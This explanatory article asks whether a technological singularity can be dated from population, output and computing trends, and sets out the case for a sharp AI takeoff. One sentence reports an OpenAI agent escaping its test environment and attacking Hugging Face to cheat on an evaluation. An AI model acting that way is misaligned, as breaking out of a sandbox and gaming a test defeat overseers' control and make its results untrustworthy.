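# Can a technological singularity be dated from the growth of collective intelligence? Timelines and the sharp takeoff debate

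## What a singularity, a takeoff and collective intelligence are

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technical progress becomes so fast that forecasts based on the past fail. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. Others expect it to come from the growth of humanity as a whole, as population rises, knowledge accumulates and tools improve, and some have calculated a date by extending one of these trends. Whether such a calculation makes sense depends first on what "singularity" means.

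The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to technological progress. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no well-defined value, often because it grows without limit near that point, as 1/x does near x = 0. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings that later authors gave the term and sorted them into three main groups. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) had already divided the discussion into much the same three: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon.

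### Three meanings of "singularity"

Accelerating change is the idea that technology helps people make better technology, so the pace of change itself rises. The modest version is only that the last few decades are a poor guide to the next few. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict when a given machine will arrive. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did this in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, predicting human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. He accepts that any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out, but expects a new method to take over each time and the curve to continue.

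The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

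A machine that beat people only at designing machines would be enough to start the loop, so the argument doesn't need a machine that meets Good's full definition. The argument also doesn't specify how fast the loop would run. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* splits the loop into better AI software, better chip designs and more chip production. Training a new model takes the least time, and building new chip factories takes the most. The loop's generation time is how long one full turn takes, and events would unfold very differently if it were a few weeks rather than a few years.

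In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) kept Good's loop as the cause but emphasized the limits it would put on prediction. Once minds greater than human drive progress, he wrote, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge compared the change to an earlier one in evolution. People can test inventions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them through the survival of animals, and he expected superhuman minds to open a similar gap. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches.

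Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If Vinge is right, nobody can see that far, and if Good is right, computing power will have started growing much faster long before then, because faster minds will be doing the research. A trend can still help to date the arrival of the first superhuman machine, and Vinge used hardware trends this way when he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would come within the twentieth century.

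### The announcements of 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported both statements in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Then in December Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Altman's two statements contradict each other if they date the same event.

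Journalists also disagreed about what the July sentence meant. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it as a claim that AI can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez connected it with *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay in which Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman added that daily life so far looked much less strange than one might expect.

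If "singularity" means accelerating change, the claim that one is happening is easy to defend but hard to test. An exponential curve looks the same from every point, flat behind and steep ahead, so a person could date the singularity to any year with equal justification.

Good's meaning makes the claim testable, and the evidence fits being "on the eve" of a singularity, not "in" one. In August 2026, by Axios' account, the industry had yet to reach full recursive self-improvement, the point where AI can repeatedly help build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres. Musk's supporting remark was that AI is "already superhuman at many things", but Good's meaning requires "all". Altman himself, in December, described full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pushed, and wanted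 limits on how fast and how far it may go.

In Vinge's sense, the answer is mixed. Altman said in December that it is hard to have strong intuitions about models much smarter than people, and would make no confident prediction even about 2029. In the same conversation he forecast an end to the common cold and said that people 20 or 30 years from now would be amazed at how badly we live today. Someone facing an opaque wall would have no grounds for even these loose forecasts.

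Part of the July excitement was over an OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and that this had not happened. Good's definition requires neither. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that there will be a single moment, because intelligence has many dimensions and machines advance unevenly along them. He calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer wording.

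According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, researchers working to align AI with human aims now rarely use the word "singularity". But Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that nearly every discussion of AI safety he comes across still centres on Good's loop.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Money at a fixed interest rate grows this way, and it never becomes infinite, however long it grows. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises. Suppose a quantity takes 16 years to double, then 8, then 4, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The first five doublings take 31 years, and each later one takes half the time remaining before year 32, so infinitely many doublings fit within 32 years.

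| Year | Doubling always takes 16 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 31 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | no finite value |

The two columns are close for the first 16 years; at year 8 they are 1.41 and 1.33. The right-hand column is 32/(32 − *t*), where *t* is the year. It grows without limit as *t* approaches 32, so the curve has a finite-time singularity at year 32.

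The shape of a growth curve depends on how strongly a quantity's size affects its speed of growth. Sandberg discusses an equation for knowledge, *X*′ = *gX*^φ, in which *X* is the stock of knowledge, *X*′ the speed at which it grows and *g* a constant. If the exponent φ equals 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The right-hand column of the table has φ = 2. The date is sensitive to φ. If the first doubling takes 16 years, the singularity falls in year 32 for φ = 2, about year 55 for φ = 1.5 and about year 239 for φ = 1.1.

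*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) repeats an argument that applies this arithmetic to AI. In the argument, computing speed doubles every two years of research, and the researchers are programs that run on the computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and the next takes three. Continued without end, these periods add up to four years. The argument assumes that research consists entirely of thinking and never has to wait for a factory or an experiment.

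Hardly anyone believes that a quantity would actually reach infinity. If the quantity in the table were the number of people on Earth, doubling it between year 30 and year 31 would require every woman and girl alive, whatever her age, to bear two children in twelve months. The model would therefore fail well before year 32. Other quantities have other limits. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, and Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule out infinite computation as well. If a curve reaches infinity on a certain date, one of its assumptions must fail before then. Sandberg quotes a passage in which such points "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

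The equation does not determine which regime comes next. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera that links population, technology and natural resources and begins with hyperbolic growth. If resources run out first, population levels off and then probably declines. If population becomes large while resources still last, it grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Some economists choose equations that cannot produce an infinity. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time, and that one with a singularity may describe the present and near future quite accurately.

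A growth mode is a long period of roughly exponential growth at one characteristic rate. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. We would expect knowledge to grow this way if the universe held a limited number of useful facts to discover.

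### Takeoff: speed, continuity and starting date

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Good suspected that the gap between the two was small. He thought a machine with ordinary human ability would not be worth its cost, since people are cheaper to produce, but that it was fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

A sharp takeoff, also called fast, hard or "foom", lasts months or less. A gradual takeoff, also called slow or soft, takes years or decades, with large effects visible along the way. AISafety.info warns that people have used these words in overlapping and shifting senses, and much of the confusion comes from treating speed and continuity as one thing. A continuous takeoff passes through every intermediate level, while a discontinuous one skips some. The hyperbola in the table is continuous, yet it quadruples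 in the three years after year 28. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts something similar, a "slow takeoff" that turns into hyperbolic growth, and he considers an intelligence explosion very likely.

Steady progress can also look like a jump. In a sketch that Sandberg takes from Yudkowsky, machine ability rises in a straight line from far below the human level. For a long time people notice little progress, because they are poor at seeing differences among things much less intelligent than they are. Machines then seem to improve suddenly as they cross the narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one.

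When a takeoff starts is a separate question from how long it lasts. A gradual takeoff that began in 2026 and took twenty years would produce far-superhuman AI fourteen years sooner than a sharp one that began in 2060 and took three months. Evidence that a takeoff will start early is therefore not evidence that it will be fast, and doubts about a sharp takeoff do not show that there is plenty of time.

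Authors also differ on where a takeoff would happen. In a debate between the two, Yudkowsky expected a sudden rise inside one self-improving system, and Hanson expected a more gradual rise spread across many, though both thought change would eventually become very fast. Even if an intelligence explosion happened rapidly in the labs, Axios notes, it could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and governments have to build up expertise.

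### Collective intelligence and its stand-ins

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems. At the smallest scale, the group is a handful of people working on a task together, or a crowd whose average guess at the weight of an ox is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Psychologists can test groups of this size much as they test individuals.

The next scale is a culture that accumulates knowledge. A shipbuilder inherits designs that no one person could have worked out in a lifetime, and passes them on slightly improved. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg summarises, stresses the shared medium in which people leave their solutions for others to find. A better medium spreads solutions faster, as print did after handwriting, and some of those solutions improve the medium itself.

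The largest scale is a whole civilisation with its machines. Good expected that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers working closely together. Vinge counted large computer networks, together with their users, among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. He wrote in 1993 that the Internet's progress "may run us into the Singularity before anything else", and he thought amplifying human minds was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building pure AI. On this view, AI systems are part of the collective whose growth is being measured. Believers in a sharp takeoff expect one part of that collective to far outpace the rest.

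Nobody has a scale for the intelligence of a civilisation, so forecasters extend something they can count.

Population is the oldest proxy for collective intelligence, because more people should mean more inventors. But it doesn't account for schooling, health or whether inventors can communicate with one another. Economic output captures some of this, since a more intelligent society usually produces more, but it also rises when someone finds oil, and it values things at their price. In the interview that Sanders reports, Altman expects AI to make so many things cheap that GDP may fall while life gets much better. If that happened, output would fall during a singularity even as collective intelligence grew.

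Publication counts come closer to measuring knowledge, but they also rise when authors split one finding into three papers. In Hutter's extreme example, a library that holds every possible book contains no information. Computing power has the cleanest record, but it measures only the speed and quantity of calculation. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to experience a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight.

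Even with better data, the shape of a growth curve would depend on the scale, and intelligence, unlike people and dollars, has no natural unit. If ability rises by one step each time computing power doubles, exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in ability. But if ability rises faster than computing power, the same growth in computing could mean an explosion in ability. A date at which a curve reaches infinity therefore applies to the measure used in place of intelligence, and another measure of the same civilisation may give a different date or none.

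## The case that past growth points to a date

Forecasters can't count collective intelligence, but it makes sense to date a singularity from population and economic output if these grow by the same process. Proponents describe a feedback loop in which more people find more ideas, better technology supports more people, and better connections carry each idea to more of the people who can use it. Population and output show how fast the loop has run. If it keeps following the same rule, forecasters can calculate a date with simple mathematics.

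### Why growth should speed itself up

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Kremer (1993) assumes that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Everyone can benefit from each invention because any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough, a property economists call nonrivalry. Technology therefore improves twice as fast for every member of a population twice as large.

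Kremer takes from Thomas Malthus the idea that technology in turn increases population. For most of history, better tools made populations larger but not lastingly richer. A new crop raised incomes for a while, so more children survived, and the population grew until income fell back to the level at which births and deaths balanced.

*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) explains the role of connections in growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population growth slows as they multiply. People can communicate and so form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles one player in "a two-person game with nature as its opponent", which a larger coalition should play better.

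These forecasters treat the whole world as one unit because ideas cross borders. Kremer notes that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire, but the technologies it can use were invented by at least as many people as those available to Zaire. According to *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, major innovations from the Middle East were already reaching East Asia in the third millennium BCE, and by the end of the first millennium BCE the overwhelming majority of humanity lived within a single "World System".

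### Two equations and a hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev and colleagues wrote the loop as two equations, which Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, adopts:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N*

d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

*N* is population, *T* is the productivity of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The product *bT* is the number of people that current technology can support. In the first equation, population grows until it reaches this limit. In the second, technology grows at the rate *cN*, so it improves faster when there are more people.

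Suppose that population stays close to its ceiling, so that *N* ≈ *bT*. Population can then grow only as fast as the ceiling rises:

d*N*/d*t* ≈ *b* × d*T*/d*t* = *b* × *cNT* = *cN* × *bT* ≈ *cN*²

The approximation is more accurate than it looks, because the two equations over time bring population to a fixed share of the ceiling, *a*/(*a* + *c*), and from then on its growth rate is exactly *cN*.

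In this equation 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *c*, every year, so it must reach zero on some date *t*₀. Solving for *N* gives the hyperbola *N* = 1/(*c*(*t*₀ − *t*)), which becomes infinite at *t*₀. The time left until *t*₀ is 1 divided by the current growth rate, so a population growing at 2% a year would reach that date in 50 years, and one growing at 1% in 100.

Growth in any one period is too noisy to date a singularity by itself. In Kremer's table of world population, growth averaged 0.83% a year at the start of the twentieth century, which would put the date near 2020, and 2.0% in the 1960s, which would put it near 2010. The fourteenth century would give no date, because the Mongol invasions had already left the population smaller than it would otherwise have been and the Black Death then killed more people. Forecasters therefore fit the curve to the whole record. Heylighen reports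 that Korotayev's equations account for more than 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, had reached nearly the same curve in 1960 without a model of technology. They supposed only that the growth rate rises with some power of population, and let the data determine the power. They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copies of one another. The best fit was

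*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. An exponent of exactly 1 would give Korotayev's hyperbola, and theirs was 0.990 ± 0.009. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%.

The fitted population curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. Naming the exact day was a joke, and it gives a false impression of precision because the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Population has not followed the curve since about 1970.

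According to the paper, earlier rulers could also have predicted the date by applying the same equation to the population evidence of their day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the uncertainty had fallen to about ten years. A hyperbola appeals to forecasters because, if the curve is right, the date becomes clearer as it approaches.

The paper acknowledges that its equation has limits. Run backwards, the equation places the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning so far back. It also doesn't expect an infinite population. It argues that growth would have to stop, and that hunger would probably not be the cause, since technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations. People would be "squeezed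 to death" instead. The paper proposes holding the average family to just above two children.

The paper relates to collective intelligence through the coalition, and this connection holds only if people's joint ability to overcome natural hazards keeps rising with their number. The paper does not discuss machine intelligence.

### A million years of population

Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the curve and tested it over a much longer span, using data for 37 periods starting in 1,000,000 BC. If the explanation is right, a graph of growth rate against population should be a straight line through zero, and it nearly is. Each extra billion people was associated with growth about half a percentage point faster. Population alone accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when longer periods get more weight. Population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the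 year 1, by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s.

The model could fit the data well even if population doesn't drive technological growth. Technology might speed up its own growth regardless of how many people there are, with population rising as a result. Kremer calculates that for this explanation to match the historical record, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate didn't rise by anything close to that.

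His other evidence comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated several groups of people for about ten thousand years. If more people means more inventions, regions that started with more people should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, as predicted, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five regions falling in the predicted order would be 1 in 120.

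Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Kremer's equation also underpredicts the population of the Americas relative to the Old World. Still, this comparison is the best evidence in the literature that the size of a connected population affects how fast it learns, because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to a series that only goes up.

Kremer does not derive a date from past growth. He observes in a footnote that his simple equation would produce an infinite population in finite time "were it not for the demographic transition", the shift to small families that has followed rising incomes. In his fuller model, which includes this shift, technology eventually improves faster than people can reproduce, so income per person rises. Richer parents have fewer children, and population growth slows. In the versions he finds most plausible, population, technology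 and income then all settle into steady growth.

### From births to a global brain

World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and then fell, so dating a singularity from past growth now requires the feedback loop to continue through something other than births. Heylighen proposes that the loop shifted from increasing the number of people to increasing what each person can do. Biologists distinguish species that produce many short-lived offspring from those that invest heavily in a few, and he argues that people moved towards the second strategy as life became safer. Parents with two children can give each one better health and more schooling, which makes each more likely to invent something. Better technology in turn makes further improvements in health and schooling possible.

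Korotayev's equations must change for this to work. When *N* stops growing, d*T*/d*t* = *cNT* gives technology a constant growth rate, so it grows exponentially and never reaches infinity at any date. For growth to be hyperbolic again, each person's inventiveness must rise as technology improves. If inventiveness rises in proportion to technology, d*T*/d*t* is proportional to *T*², and *T* again reaches infinity on a particular date. Heylighen thinks that some such rise is happening and that productivity indices could reveal it, but he doesn't measure it.

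He puts more weight on networks, the latest form of the shared medium in which people leave solutions for others. He calls this kind of cooperation stigmergy. Most of the people who write a Wikipedia article never meet or correspond, and each corrects what the last one left. Ants find short paths to food in a similar way, by following and reinforcing one another's trails.

His clearest numerical example of an improving medium is the speed of long-distance messages. A letter that took a rider a month to deliver moved at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second, the first links between computers in the 1960s about 300, and optical fibre billions by 2007. The first two steps each multiplied the speed by a hundred, and the last multiplied it by several million in about forty years. This is faster than exponential growth, though it measures the speed of messages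 and not the quality of the ideas in them.

Heylighen expects the web to become a "global brain". Software would learn from the paths users take and strengthen useful links, much as a brain strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. People would supply the new ideas, and the shared medium would do for them what conscious thought does for the specialised parts of one brain. He compares this change to the origin of animals, when single cells became parts of larger organisms. For him, a singularity is the point at which humanity and its machines begin to function as such an organism, with an intelligence we cannot now imagine.

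### Output and share prices

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) extrapolated economic records as well as population. They had studied how materials break and how stock markets crash, and they suspected that human growth was heading for a similar critical point. Fitting a plain curve of von Foerster's type, with the date and exponent free, gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index of American share prices, and 2067 for the S&P index.

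They thought these dates were unreliable because the data swing widely around the curve, so they extended the formula to include the swings. In the extended formula, growth alternately runs ahead of the trend and falls behind it, and each cycle is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.8 as the date approaches. Cracks in a material under stress can accumulate in the same pattern before it fails. The new formula cut the typical error for population to about a quarter of its previous value and moved the best-fitting date to 2056. After repeating the fit on several versions of the data, they settled on 2052 ± 10. An even more complex formula gave 2053 for the Dow Jones.

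The close agreement impressed them, but it partly reflects their choices in the analysis. The population data also allowed a second solution, at 2079, and the fit changed markedly when they dropped the data after 1970. For world output, they tried only dates between 2040 and 2060 and found that the curve matched reasonably well.

Johansen and Sornette considered falling birth rates consistent with their predicted date. They compared the slowdown to what happens when a coin spinning on a table settles. The coin wobbles faster and faster, and in theory the wobble would become infinitely fast, but friction stops it just before that. In their view, the slowdown in population growth since 1970 is a similar effect, and it shows that humanity has already entered the transition. Growth peaked about 80 years before their date, a gap of only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied. But the same argument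 could be used to excuse almost any slowdown, so little evidence could show that the date is wrong. They link their curve to intelligence through technology, arguing that population, capital and research can reach a singularity together even when none of them would alone.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful attempt using economic output. He used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and preferred output to population because he considered it a better sign of a society's capacity to innovate. He worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which also published his plain-language account.

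Earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as error. Roodman built the accidents into the history. In simplified form, his equation for world output *y* is

growth rate of *y* = *sy*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

where *s* sets the overall pace and *δ* covers steady wear or gain that doesn't depend on size. A plague or a lucky invention changes the level of output, and the new level changes all later growth. The exponent *B* decides the shape of the curve. At zero, growth is exponential, and above zero it accelerates. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half.

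When he ran the fitted equation forward from 10,000 BCE many times, he got a wide range of histories. In one, output exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. The real record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations that start from actual 2019 output, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. The probability in the model that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

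Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the equation would make infinity merely possible, but it made almost no difference. The tiny probability is calculated as if the equation were right, so it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. His own tests showed that growth since 1990 has been slower than the equation predicts from earlier history. If the equation is right, the acceleration would be obvious well before infinity. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% now.

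Roodman uses round numbers to show why investment in technology has this effect. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would by itself double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36. Output grows fourfold, then ninefold and, if the pattern continues, 49-fold.

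Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society spends on research. Roodman considers this assumption weaker than the alternative, that the rate depends on spending. In his example, the economy remains unstable even if each discovery makes the next one harder, unless the difficulty rises much faster than American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest.

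He doesn't take the infinity literally. New methods take time to spread, and that delay alone would keep output finite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks AI is the most plausible way for the old pattern to continue.

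### Computing power

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Sandberg shows that in Kurzweil's model the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which is faster than ordinary exponential growth but still gives a finite value for every year. A date therefore has to come from a threshold that the curve crosses.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from Kurzweil's 2005 book. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or roughly 10¹⁶ per person. He then asked when the world would manufacture that much computing capacity in one year.

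| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| New capacity per year, if the world spends $10¹² | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times greater |

The top row implies a billionfold improvement in 12 to 15 years, or a doubling about every five or six months. At that pace, an error of a factor of a thousand in Kurzweil's estimate for the brain would move his date by only about five years.

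The choice of threshold matters much more. Kurzweil decided that matching all human brains, which he expected in the early 2030s, would not expand our intelligence enough to count as a singularity, but that exceeding them a billionfold would. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching them would not already be disruptive. With that lower threshold, the same calculation puts the singularity more than ten years earlier.

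The date of human-level AI also depends on software, and Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of databases of scans and models were doubling every year, so researchers would understand the brain well enough to reproduce its abilities by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that this shows that understanding is growing quickly, not that it will be sufficient by then. Predicting a date from the growth rate would also require knowing how much researchers understood at the start and how much they need to understand, and both are unknown.

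His assumption is therefore more specific than those behind the population and output curves. He assumes that a machine that calculates as much as a brain, and is organised in a similar way, will be as intelligent as the brain's owner. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) also extrapolates the growth of computing power, but its curve becomes a hyperbola only once AI takes over its own engineering.

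### Turning points

Another way to project a date is to extrapolate the shrinking gaps between major events. According to Roodman, the French scholar François Meyer may have been the first to find a law of acceleration in human history, in 1947, using four upswings in development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about 40% as long as the one before. If they kept shrinking at that rate, they would reach zero around 2180.

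Other lists point to earlier dates. Sandberg describes one by Gerald Hawkins, whose five "mindsteps" converge on 2053. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports that a simple function with a singularity near 2029 fits Kurzweil's series of turning points almost perfectly. The singularity falls at about 2027 for a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently, which starts with the origin of life. Both functions closely resemble von Foerster's equation for population.

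These curves cover the longest history, but they depend on which events someone chooses to include and on the assumption that the frequency of such events measures how capable life, and later civilisation, has become.

### How far the dates agree

Heylighen compared four of these forecasts in 2007: Vinge's 2005 to 2030, von Foerster's 2026, Kurzweil's 2045, and Johansen and Sornette's 2052 ± 10. He concluded that authors had placed the singularity around 2040, "give or take a decade or two", which matched his own intuition. He did not fit a new curve, and he considered the date much less important than the change itself.

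| Forecast | Quantity extended | Date | Assumed link to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population | 2026.87 ± 5.5 | A larger coalition of people copes better with nature |
| Vinge | Computer hardware | 2005–2030 | Enough hardware makes superhuman minds possible |
| Kurzweil | Computing capacity per dollar | 2029 and 2045 | Brain-like software on enough hardware thinks as well as a brain |
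| Johansen and Sornette | Population and share prices | 2052 ± 10 | People, capital and technology drive one another |
| Heylighen | Other authors' dates | About 2040, ± 10 to 20 | People and networks form a global brain |
| Roodman | World output | 2047 ± 16 (median) | A richer world can innovate more |

Population and output are largely the same evidence, so their agreement adds little support. Scholars estimate output before about 1800 mainly from population, because most people then lived barely above subsistence. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for example, is four million people multiplied by $400 each. Any curve that fits ancient population will come close to fitting ancient output too.

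The computing record is separate, but Kurzweil's 2045 marks a different kind of event from Roodman's 2047. Roodman's equation stops giving finite answers in 2047, whereas 2045 is the year a quantity passes a threshold that Kurzweil chose. With the lower threshold, his date would have fallen in the early 2030s, near the beginning of Roodman's range.

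## The case for a sharp takeoff

Forecasters who date a singularity from population, output or computing power assume that the process behind past growth will continue. Defenders of a sharp takeoff expect machines to start a much faster process. Their argument has four premises:

- Machines can do AI research.
- Better machines do it better.
- The gains compound faster than the remaining problems get harder.
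- Nothing outside the loop sets its pace.

A sharp takeoff needs all four conditions. If problems get harder faster than ability grows, the feedback loop fades out. If every improvement has to wait for a new chip factory, growth may still run away, but over years or decades.

Yudkowsky defended this argument in a long exchange of blog posts with Hanson in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) then restated it as a question of how much extra thinking a mind gets in return when it invests thinking in becoming a better thinker.

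### Machines as researchers

Machines already do some AI research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several examples. Researchers used AI in 2016 to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. By 2026 AI systems were helping to write code for new ones and running experiments to improve them. People still direct this work, so these examples don't show that machines can do all AI research. But Yudkowsky thinks the self-improvement loop could start well below the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

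The loop continues only if each more able machine can design a still more able successor. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the "proportionality thesis", which holds that if the designer's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of what it can design rises by as much.

Yudkowsky expects large returns because an AI could improve in ways that no human research team can. A company that wants more research from people can only hire more of them. Extra computing power could run more copies of an AI or make it faster or larger, and better software could make it think better. He expects better design to help most and extra copies to help least. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so a hundred people can't do in one year what ten people do in ten. Numbers also can't make up for a lack of ability, since no number of chimpanzees could do a physicist's work.

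Computer chess shows how much programs can gain from better design. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion calculations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. This is evidence that software leaves room for large gains, but human programmers made these improvements, so it doesn't show that machines can find such gains by themselves.

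### When gains compound

Yudkowsky explains compounding with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and some of these neutrons split other atoms. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

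For AI, *k* would be how large a further improvement each improvement makes possible. If each gain in ability leads to another half as large, the gains never add up to more than twice the first. If each gain leads to another that is 10% larger, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times the first.

The time each step takes matters as much as *k*. Most neutrons appear at once, but about 0.6% come later, from fragments of the split atoms. Fermi's reactor needed these late neutrons to get *k* above 1, which is why the chain reaction grew so slowly. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. In AI, the immediate neutrons correspond to improvements a system can make on existing computers, such as rewriting its own code, and the late ones to improvements that need a new chip factory.

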